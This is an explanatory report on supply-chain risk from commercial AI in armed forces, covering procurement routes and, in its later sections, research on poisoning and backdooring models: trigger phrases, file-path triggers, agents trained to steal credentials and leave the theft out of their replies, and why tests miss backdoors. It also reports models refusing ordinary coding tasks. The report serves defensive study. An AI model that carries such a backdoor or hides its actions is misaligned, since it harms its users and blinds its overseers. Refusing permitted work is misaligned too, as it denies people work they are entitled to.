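# Supply-chain risk from commercial AI in military systems, and how interoperability can spread a compromise

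## What an AI supply chain contains and where its risks begin

Armed forces now buy AI models, software and cloud services that companies made for civilian customers, or build their own systems on top of them. The supply chain of such a system consists of its chips, cloud services, data, model, software, connectors and updates, and the people with access to any of these. If something goes wrong at any point in the chain, the harm can surface much later and somewhere else, even for users who were careful.

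In 2016, a group presumed to be North Korean attacked South Korea's military through its antivirus software. The group first broke into the antivirus supplier, then took and studied digital certificates and source code, according to military prosecutors' findings that Choi reports in *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies*. It then entered the Ministry of National Defense's own relay server for the antivirus product and spread malware from there. The military kept its internal network separate from the internet, which should have stopped the malware. But someone had left a connector between the two in place after maintenance work, according to a lawmaker's remarks to the Wall Street Journal, relayed by Business Insider. The same lawmaker said that the stolen files included war plans Seoul had drawn up with Washington, and that the military still could not catalogue nearly 80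 percent of the leaked data, as Choe reported in *North Korean Hackers Stole U.S.-South Korean War Plans, Lawmaker Says* (2017).

In a direct intrusion, the attacker breaks into the target itself, for instance by sending a ministry clerk a phishing email, and does the damage there. Supply-chain risk begins upstream, nearer the makers of a component, and travels downstream towards its final users. *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces* (Paulus, 2025), a study for the German foreign-policy institute SWP, describes the consequences for users. One event can hit all of a vendor's customers at once. A military's own strong defences also help less than one would expect, because almost every chain contains some poorly protected member, perhaps a small firm or a free software project that one person maintains as a hobby. The user often cannot see that member and usually has to rely on somebody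 far upstream to fix the problem.

The Korean case was only partly a supply-chain attack, because the intruders broke into the supplier first but still had to enter a ministry server themselves. The supply chain is also not always an attacker's best option. Paulus points out that bribing an insider may be easier, and that in open war, physically destroying a position is often cheaper and faster.

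### Five layers, and one imagined tool

Suppose an army wants software that marks vehicles in drone video for a human analyst. It hires a systems integrator, a contractor that combines products from several suppliers into one system. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, divides an AI system such as this one into five layers, worked out partly in a workshop with people from government and industry.

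The lowest layer is hardware. The tool needs graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and perhaps a small computing board on the drone so that it keeps working when the radio link drops. These parts run firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, which someone with access could alter before delivery. In joint guidance from March 2026, agencies from eight countries judged that most hardware risks mirror those of conventional systems. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the guidance as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

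The layer above the hardware is compute infrastructure, which includes the rented cloud machines or the army's own cluster where the integrator trains and tests the tool. It also includes the automated pipelines that build each new version of the software. These pipelines commonly download packages from public registries, often unsupervised, so an abandoned or malicious package can end up in the product without anyone at the integrator choosing it.

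The AI core, the part most people mean when they talk about AI, consists of data, algorithm and model. Our integrator would probably download a vision model that another company has already trained on ordinary photographs, then train it further on aerial pictures in which people have labelled the vehicles. The download is a file of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The labels may come from an outside annotation firm, in which case at least two companies besides the integrator will have influenced what the tool classifies as a truck before the army sees it.

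Deployment means moving the finished model into live use and maintaining it there. It includes the software that runs the model, the registry of versions, access controls and monitoring. The file format engineers use to save a model can also create risk, since some formats can carry program code that runs when a user loads the file.

The last layer, integration and user interfaces, consists of the screen the analyst sees, the connectors to the army's mapping and command systems, and the step at which a person confirms or rejects a marked vehicle. A connector with more permissions than it needs gives an intruder a way into those systems. The analyst's corrections may also become training data for the AI core, so the supply chain can continue after delivery.

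*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) covers only the software part of the chain, but it gives the best idea of scale. It examines 48 open-source projects that a typical AI system might combine and counts their dependencies. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Counting indirect dependencies as well brings the total to 11,508 packages. The whole stack contains roughly 392 million lines of code, which is more than any integrator or army reads.

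Unsurprisingly, 78 percent of participants in a survey by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people answered, so the figure deserves little weight by itself. The list of "grey zones", places where control and accountability are fragmented or unclear, is more useful. Several of these would exist in the imagined tool. Boards on drones and other devices in the field often go without security patches. An annotation firm's errors become hard to trace once a developer has trained a model on them. When two organisations share data or a model, each may assume that the other is checking it.

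Breaches tend to lead to disputes over blame. After the 2016 theft, the South Korean government sued the network contractor and the antivirus supplier for 5 billion won, arguing among other things that they had connected two networks they should have kept separate. Choi reports that the court ruled against the government.

### How trouble enters and how it travels

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Most software products contain vulnerabilities. A compromise is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a component, or unauthorised access gained through it. A failure occurs when the system does not do its job, for whatever reason. Any of the three can occur without the other two, but people who speak loosely of supply-chain "attacks" often treat a vulnerability or a failure as proof of a compromise.

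Paulus sorts the origins of supply-chain risk into four categories, only two of which involve an attacker. In a third-party attack, outsiders break into one member of the chain to reach another further down. In an insider attack, the attacker is already part of the chain, such as an employee under pressure from a foreign intelligence service or a company that a hostile government has taken control of. In free software, an attacker can also become an insider by volunteering. Between 2022 and 2024, one or more unknown people took over maintenance of XZ Utils, a widely used component of Linux servers, and inserted a backdoor, hidden access that stays inactive until a particular command arrives. Others found it through a series of coincidences before it could do damage, so the software was compromised but did not fail.

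In 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty automatic update that crashed an estimated 8.5 million devices. No attacker was involved, and Paulus puts the case in her third category, inadvertent mistakes. The US Department of Defense used CrowdStrike's product but reported no impact on its operations.

Her fourth category, lack of maintenance, is less dramatic but perhaps more awkward for an army, because its equipment stays in service for decades. Software without updates accumulates known weaknesses, and some of it stops being useful. Ukraine's F-16 fighters carry a radar-jamming module whose software needs regular updates to match enemy radars, and only the US Air Force could supply them. When the United States briefly suspended military aid in March 2025, the aircraft were at risk of becoming unusable even though every part worked as designed.

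A problem can reach the customer in three ways, whatever its origin. It can come in the finished product, either at installation or in a later update, which is how Russian services used the software vendor SolarWinds in 2019–20 and the satellite operator Viasat in 2022. It can come in a single component, which makes detection even harder because the attacker doesn't need to touch the vendor's systems. Or it can come through access that the customer has granted to a service provider, such as a cloud host or a maintenance firm. Some experts would not count service access as a software supply-chain problem, since it doesn't require anyone to alter the software. Paulus includes it because the incidents look much alike and the same measures often help against both, which seems more practical for an army deciding what to guard against.

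She was writing about software in general, but the three routes apply fairly well to the vehicle-marking tool. The integrator's monthly update is the product route. The downloaded vision model is a component, like any code library. The cloud host and the engineers who log in to retrain the model have service access.

### What AI adds to ordinary software risk

Nearly everything so far would also apply to a payroll program, but AI gets its behaviour from a different source. Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows. Nobody writes the rule a vision model uses to tell a tank from a lorry; developers choose the data and training method, and the model learns the rule as millions or billions of weights. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, bases its analysis on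 this difference. Someone who can change the training data can therefore change the model's behaviour without altering any code, a technique known as data poisoning. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) adds that this need not require technical hacking skill, only an understanding of which inputs will influence a model.

Annotators also mislabel training data by mistake. Berghoff and colleagues cite research in which up to 30 percent of the labels in a data set were wrong. An investigator who finds mislabelled vehicles in the tool's training pictures may be unable to tell whether the errors were deliberate.

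The second difference is how much inspection reveals. Cesarano and Monperrus separate artefacts whose behaviour a person can work out from their contents, such as program code, from trained ones, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. An engineer can compare two versions of a program and see what changed, but comparing two versions of a model yields only a very long list of altered numbers. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, confirms that the army received the same file the publisher released, but New Zealand's NCSC warns that it cannot detect changes made before publication. Repeating the training would not help either, because according to Cesarano and Monperrus it will not reproduce the same weights bit for bit.

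Engineers can read ordinary code to look for a backdoor, though they may still miss it. The XZ backdoor was in a public project and was found partly by luck. For neural networks, Berghoff and colleagues concluded in 2020 that attacks can be noticed essentially only through wrong behaviour. The 2026 guidance describes malicious changes to a model as hard to detect before testing, and methods for explaining models as still evolving.

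That makes testing very important, but tests can't cover every possible input. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and eight bits per value, holds 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits. There are therefore 2 to the power of 1,204,224 possible pictures, a number more than 360,000 digits long. Most of these are meaningless noise that no drone will ever film, but any test set still covers only a tiny fraction of what the tool could encounter, so a model that misbehaves only on some rare input will pass.

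Wrong outputs are also hard to notice. A faulty program often crashes, while a faulty model keeps giving answers in the usual form. Cesarano and Monperrus cite GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers on one benchmark fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months. OpenAI published no list of changes, and customers had no older version to go back to. No attacker was involved in this case either. In the army's tool, the output for a missed vehicle looks the same as the output for an empty field, so the analyst would have to find the error by watching the original video, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

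### Why an ally's suppliers matter

Interoperability is the ability of different forces' systems to exchange information and work together. Allies want it because it lets each country use equipment and intelligence it does not have itself. For example, one country's drone can find a target for another country's artillery.

The drawback is that the supply chain now crosses national borders. Paulus observes that forces within an alliance depend on their allies' IT systems, and therefore on parts of a supply chain that they do not know about and where they cannot manage the risk. The United States had no say in how a South Korean contractor wired a data centre in 2016, yet some of the plans reportedly stolen from the centre were partly American.

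## How commercial AI products reach armed forces

A sailor filling in a travel form and an analyst picking targets may both be using a model from the same company, but the two models may have arrived by different routes, with different people checking each one. A force can buy a model directly from its developer or receive one inside a system built by an integrator. A subcontractor can download a free model and pass it up the supply chain, perhaps without telling anyone. A model may also write some of the software a force receives without being delivered itself.

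### Buying from the developer

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype AI tools for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork, much of it redacted, which Biddle's outlet sued to obtain. According to Biddle, the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now running on the department's classified networks.

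In December 2025 the department announced GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work by more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal first offered Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, as Kelley reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). On 31 August the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The military version of ChatGPT is meant for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration.

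It is harder to establish which models run on the classified networks. In May 2026 the department issued new contracts for those networks to suppliers including Nvidia and SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), but SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products the contracts covered. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the fullest later account in September. He told reporters that the move away from Anthropic's Claude was about 90 percent complete and would be finished by the end of the month, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The move followed a dispute over what the military could use Claude for. Michael also described people using ChatGPT and Grok in the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting software.

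On this route, the department's main published check covers where the model runs. All three GenAI.mil models have cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for cloud environments that handle sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT's approval took months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). An Impact Level is a hosting standard that determines which data users may put into the service. It does not cover which web pages the model learned from or who graded its answers during training, so customers have to rely on the developer for that.

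### A model inside an integrator's system

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, makes Maven, but other companies have supplied the language model inside it. Anthropic supplied it during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, according to Poulson's newsletter. By September 2026, Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok instead. Michael said they liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster than either.

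Maven kept its name while the model inside it changed. This is convenient for the customer, but testing Maven with Claude provides little evidence of how it behaves with Grok. Michael conceded that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind.

There is a better record of what an inspection found in another integrated system, the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is meant to replace the Army's battlefield communications network. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million agreement for a prototype and brought in Microsoft, Palantir and four smaller companies, according to Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*. The Army wants to be able to add new AI models to NGC2 quickly and let soldiers and developers adjust them in the field,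 as officials explained in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Anduril boasted that it had the prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract, according to a BNN Bloomberg report (2025).

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. He found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no log of what users did, and several third-party applications had severe vulnerabilities, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*. An intruder who stole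 one account could have read everything, and without a log investigators would have had little evidence of what the intruder had done. In a passage reprinted by The Sunday Guardian, Chiulli judged that the Army had to treat the system as very high risk because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access".

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". A Palantir spokesperson said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. The Army said it had mitigated the risks. Its chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said most of the problems had taken days or weeks to resolve, though one application still needed work.

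The memo describes vulnerabilities in an early prototype, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone exploited them. They are familiar access-control faults that have little to do with AI. An Army official found them before the system was used in war, which is the purpose of such reviews. But the assurance that they have been fixed comes from the Army and its contractors, who all want the programme to continue. Each company can vouch for its own part of the system, but the Army relies on all the parts together. Palantir's answer and Chiulli's finding can both be true, because he was judging the platform together with the outside applications running on it.

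### Open weights that a supplier downloads

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A small subcontractor could take one, train it further to sort maintenance reports, and deliver it inside a larger logistics product. Because nobody bought the model, an auditor might find no invoice for it and no contract with its developer.

There seems to be no publicly documented case of this in a military programme. The nearest example is civilian. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customers could learn this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

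In November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the findings of their committees' seven-month investigation. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, mostly because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. The food-delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers, so spending figures would have missed this use.

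The chairs compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose network equipment Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that models will be harder to remove, because an engineer can adapt and rename one and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. DoorDash's experience only partly supports this. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately in most other uses. An army would probably need closer to six months, because it would also have to test and authorise the replacement. Some of the Pentagon's classified work still used Claude about six months after the order to remove it.

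The chairs are campaigning for an American alternative, and their language about Beijing reflects that. Their facts about the three companies are more reliable because they come from documents and briefings the companies supplied. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays the report's claim that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on the leading repository. That figure is weaker evidence of use, since an engineer may download a model, try it briefly and delete it.

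Whoever downloads an open model is responsible for inspecting it. The US government's review of new AI models exempts open ones, including many from China. An executive whose company had been briefed on the policy objected that open models can be just as dangerous, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The House chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal contract work and give buyers a list of the models inside a product, Smalley reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The ban would allow narrow waivers, according to Bot Mutiny.

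### AI tools that write military software

A coding assistant can affect a weapon without being installed in it, because the code it writes goes into the product. The Pentagon now encourages AI-assisted software development. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, in which Pentagon officials called the practice "a significant force multiplier" and set rules for it.

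Under the instruction, AI-generated code counts as "unverified input". It must go through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function. Developers remain accountable for the result. They may not put non-public military code into AI services that the department has not approved, and the department wants contractual guarantees that suppliers of approved services will not train outside models on its data. Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test the software.

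This leaves most of the inspection to the people reviewing the code. A test by Booz Allen, a consultancy and large US defence contractor, suggests that their task may be hard. It had four Chinese open-weight models write code and found that the flaws were often in code that looked correct, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen called the results a snapshot from a single experiment and said that they did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion. It linked the behaviour to how developers build the models, including the use of training data subject to Chinese information controls.

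The Chinese models also refused some coding tasks that touched on politically sensitive subjects in China. Of the four, MiniMax M2.5 refused most often, at 80 percent on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro least often, at 8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 2 percent of the time. MiniMax's model repeatedly refused to check the code of a US weapons system for security problems. A subtle flaw in code that otherwise works is more worrying than a refusal, because a programmer will notice a refusal, but a tired reviewer may well approve the flawed code.

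The record of models can leave out where a base model came from. A contractor who had used Cursor's Composer 2 could have met the requirement, as Harper reports it, by recording its name and version. Until the independent developer's discovery, nobody would have learned from that record that the base model came from Moonshot.

### How much the buyer can see

In the survey by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78 percent of the 18 participants reported limited or partial visibility. This is weak evidence, even for a sample that small, because the participants came from only 13 organisations and some must have been describing the same supply chain as a colleague. The 28 percent who reported a change of vendor over trust or compliance were five people. The survey also covered industries from finance to transport, so it cannot show how well a defence ministry knows its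 own suppliers.

Armed forces can have poor visibility into the commercial AI products they use. A customer who rents a hosted model sends it questions and gets answers, but sees little of the training data, the infrastructure behind the service or how the developer maintains and updates it. A customer who downloads a pre-trained model can control where it runs, but still inherits behaviour it does not fully understand. An integrator may combine both kinds of model, and the armed force then sees only what the integrator can see and chooses to pass on.

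The Pentagon's right to modify a contractor's AI system depends on the intellectual property terms it negotiates, which may or may not let it make changes without the original contractor, according to *When Deft Hands Are Needed* in Business Law Today. A defence ministry that discovers a problem may therefore have to ask the supplier to fix it.

### Are commercial models fit for military use?

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that this lack of visibility may rule out commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The argument starts from traceability, a standard requirement for military and safety-critical systems to have everything that goes into them documented throughout development, so that the buyer can be sure nobody has compromised any stage.

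Developers train commercial models on enormous collections of web data whose sources they cannot fully account for. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can ensure their own malicious examples end up in such collections. Many people also select and label the data, or score a model's answers so that it learns which ones to prefer, and any of them could damage the model deliberately or through carelessness. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that extra training and safeguards added at the end do not solve these problems, since researchers keep finding ways around them. They conclude that it may be impossible to secure commercial models to the level that military use demands, and that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from commercial ones.

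The argument is that buyers lack assurance that a commercial model has not been poisoned. It holds even if nobody has poisoned one, and it does not help a buyer estimate how likely poisoning is. The lack of assurance matters much more for some uses than for others. A poisoned model that garbles a travel form wastes someone's afternoon, while one that misreads a surveillance report could get people killed. The paper quotes a Navy chief information officer who did not recommend commercial models for "operational use cases". The Pentagon has since put them into Maven, which is clearly an operational use.

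An armed force that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own servers without sending its queries outside. It can keep one version for years and test it as long as it likes, and the developer cannot change or withdraw that copy. The House committees accepted that running Chinese models inside the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

Access to a model's weights does not restore traceability, because an engineer cannot tell from them what data the developer used for training. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data. A fully open-source model would come closer to what Khlaaf and colleagues want, but no army could read a web-sized collection of text, and the people who labelled it might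 still be anonymous.

Anyone can also alter a copy of an open model. According to the House report, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu refused roughly 95 percent of harmful requests before it was altered and between 3 and 6 percent afterward, and the change cost an estimated $4,400. Choosing an American open model instead would mean accepting a weaker one. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

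The committees found that the Chinese military is ordering some of the same model families that American companies use, including DeepSeek for a cyber training facility. A backdoor in the public weights would therefore also be in the Chinese military's copies, unless the military received a clean version. That may discourage China from planting a backdoor deliberately, but the models could still have accidental weaknesses, which Chinese military researchers could study on their own machines.

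Judging the argument also requires knowing what a force would lose without commercial models. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Cole McFaul of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, predicted in Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) that the government would lose access to "some of the best models that the United States has". Pentagon officials later insisted that the military had kept immediate access to the most advanced systems, and Michael called the transition "great". They had an interest in saying so, and even if they are right, the Pentagon replaced one commercial supplier with others, which is little evidence of what it would lose by giving up all of them. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves say governments still need to assess whether a purely military model is feasible and whether it would be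 more accurate.

An official told Vincent anonymously that they pay for Claude at home and can finish in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. Much of that gap comes from restrictions on the official tools, since GenAI.mil users could not build AI agents or connect the models to their inboxes. But strict limits carry a supply-chain risk too, because some staff will probably turn to unchecked tools if the approved ones are too slow. Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre count unofficial use of AI among their grey zones, because security teams cannot monitor tools they do not know about.

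## How a model can be corrupted before delivery

Khlaaf and colleagues objected to commercial models because a buyer cannot rule out that somebody has poisoned them. Much of the research on how models could be poisoned is newer than their paper. In nearly all of it, researchers planted backdoors themselves, so it shows what an attacker could do but not how often anyone has tried.

### How poison gets into the training data

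A developer first trains a large language model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions or does a particular job. An attacker can poison pretraining just by publishing something that ends up in the pretraining data.

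Most text that a stranger publishes online never reaches a model's training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds that a comment left under a web page would. They found comments on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled from a large public web archive. When they simulated planting their own text there, about 72 percent of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those pages then survived the filters that remove junk. Together, these rates imply that an attempt on a given page would succeed about 0.13 percent of the time (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible only with automation. They also found that text in advertisements would not get through. Graf and colleagues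 tested only one set of filters and did not plant text on real websites, so the figure for a particular developer could be quite different.

Fine-tuning data is harder for a stranger to reach, but armed forces may be more exposed there. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Norway's defence research establishment, points out that good labelled data is scarce, so a military may have to train on open data sets. An attacker could upload a poisoned data set to a popular hosting site, or infiltrate or bribe an annotation firm, such as the one that labels the aerial pictures for the vehicle-marking tool. Allies could also spread poisoned data by sharing it.

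### How a backdoor forms

During training, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right outputs more likely. A poisoned example pairs a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a mark painted on a vehicle, with the output the attacker wants. Because the trigger appears almost nowhere else in the data, the model can learn the pairing without changing its other behaviour. Clean examples do not contradict the pairing, which may be why adding more of them does little to weaken it.

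The number of poisoned documents needed to corrupt a language model may stay nearly constant as models grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, showed this at least for a simple behaviour. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase.

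One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly degraded, and by the end of training the trigger raised the score by more than 200 at all four model sizes.

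Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Applying the number 250 to other behaviours would be a mistake. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure, and Anthropic noted that earlier work had found behaviours such as writing flawed code harder to plant. Some developers have an AI model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. Souly and colleagues did not check whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that commercial models normally go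 through. They also tested no military behaviour, so their results don't show how many pictures it would take to make a model overlook a tank.

### What happens when the trigger appears

Later experiments have planted more dangerous behaviour, mostly in agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on clean data to make them agents. The poisoning was meant to make an agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker whenever a trigger appeared. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which the agent would encounter during normal work on that company's computers.

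The largest model, at 4 billion weights, issued the malicious command on 92.7 percent of test prompts when the trigger was the file path and on 10.5 percent when it was the rare characters. Both figures somewhat overstate the attacker's chance of success on a single run, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared once. But an agent in daily use would also encounter its trigger many times. The file path is the more worrying trigger for an army, because a model triggered by a path or unit name found only on military networks could, in principle, be harmless for every civilian customer who tests it.

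This attack needed far more poisoned text than the gibberish attack. In the main runs, 0.1 percent of the training text was poisoned, or about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Hu and colleagues also tried about 500,000 poisoned tokens with the rare-character trigger, slightly more than the 420,000 that had been enough to produce gibberish at every model size. The command then appeared on only 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that an attacker needs more poisoned text to implant more complicated behaviour.

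An attacker who publishes a model can control its fine-tuning directly. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) took that role and trained open-weight agents to steal the user's passwords and keys once the system date reached 2026. The agents did so on at least 99.6 percent of requests with that date, usually while also running the command the user had asked for. In the main test, their replies never mentioned the theft. An unaltered model, shown the same theft in its record of actions, mentioned it more than 90 percent of the time. The poisoned agents had learned to omit the theft because their training examples did.

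The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and most attempts succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. But clean examples helped the attacker hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also attacked in response to ordinary requests, which makes them much easier to catch.

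Both experiments planted a single fixed command. Hu and colleagues acknowledge they did not show that an attacker could plant a more adaptable behavior, such as making a coding model hide a different flaw in each program it edits.

### Changing a finished model

An attacker who can alter the finished model file does not need to touch the training data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a method that changed roughly one weight in five million in an 8-billion-weight model and worked on more than 93 percent of attempts. A checksum would expose such a change only if the change was made after the model was published. Malware scanners look for malicious code hidden in a model file, a separate and more familiar problem, and are not designed to detect changed weights, which are only numbers.

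Early evidence suggested that a buyer's own fine-tuning might not remove a backdoor from a model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. One kind of safety training even made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

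Newer results are mixed on whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file-path backdoor worked on 92.0 percent of prompts after the first round of clean fine-tuning and 92.7 percent after the last. It was also stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size for a subtler effect, a planted preference for one company over its rival. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Fine-tuning may remove a vague preference more easily than a fixed command. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, so neither trend is a safe guide to the models that armed forces buy.

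The kind of fine-tuning also affects whether a backdoor survives. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which tests backdoors planted for useful purposes, found that they often survived further training on similar data but could weaken when the new data was very different. Aerial pictures are quite different from ordinary photographs, so retraining the vehicle tool might weaken a backdoor in the downloaded model, but integrators shouldn't count on that, especially since these tests used language models.

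Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then removes it through training, hoping that this will also remove the original. Across 115 experiments on one 8-billion-weight model, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56 percent of the time. Otherwise the original survived at least in part, or its trigger began to set off the defender's backdoor instead.

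Training away the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that had survived the first step. With the better of two training methods, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs. However, an attacker can plant several backdoors at once, and the first step erased only about 36 percent of backdoors planted this way. A defender who does not know the original trigger also cannot check directly whether the treatment worked.

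### Why tests miss it

Ordinary tests measure how well a model does its job, and a backdoored model can still do it well. At the largest model size in Hu and colleagues' study, the poisoned base models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one. On a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, the fine-tuned agents never issued the malicious command. Such tests would reveal the backdoor only if a tester hit the trigger by chance.

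Suppose the army tests its vehicle-marking tool on randomly drawn pictures, and the trigger appears in a fraction q of such pictures. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − q)^n. If q is one in a million, the army has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the trigger in 100,000 tests, and a 37 percent chance of never seeing it in a million. Getting that risk down to 5 percent would take about 3 million tests, and someone would have to know the right answer for each picture.

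Even this calculation underestimates how many tests are needed, because it assumes testers notice every time the backdoor fires, and missed vehicles are easy to overlook. If testers notice only half the cases, they need about twice as many tests. The calculation also assumes the trigger can appear during testing. If a tester had run one of Pallakonda and colleagues' agents in 2025 with the correct date, q would have been zero. The tester could then have caught the backdoor only if it fired without its trigger, which happened in at most 0.6 percent of conversations in the main test.

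A trigger that is rare in testing may be common in combat. If the trigger is a painted mark, an enemy who knows about it can put it on every vehicle the night before an attack. A test result such as "no failures in 100,000 pictures" is therefore weak evidence that a model has not been sabotaged, though it is useful evidence about accidental errors.

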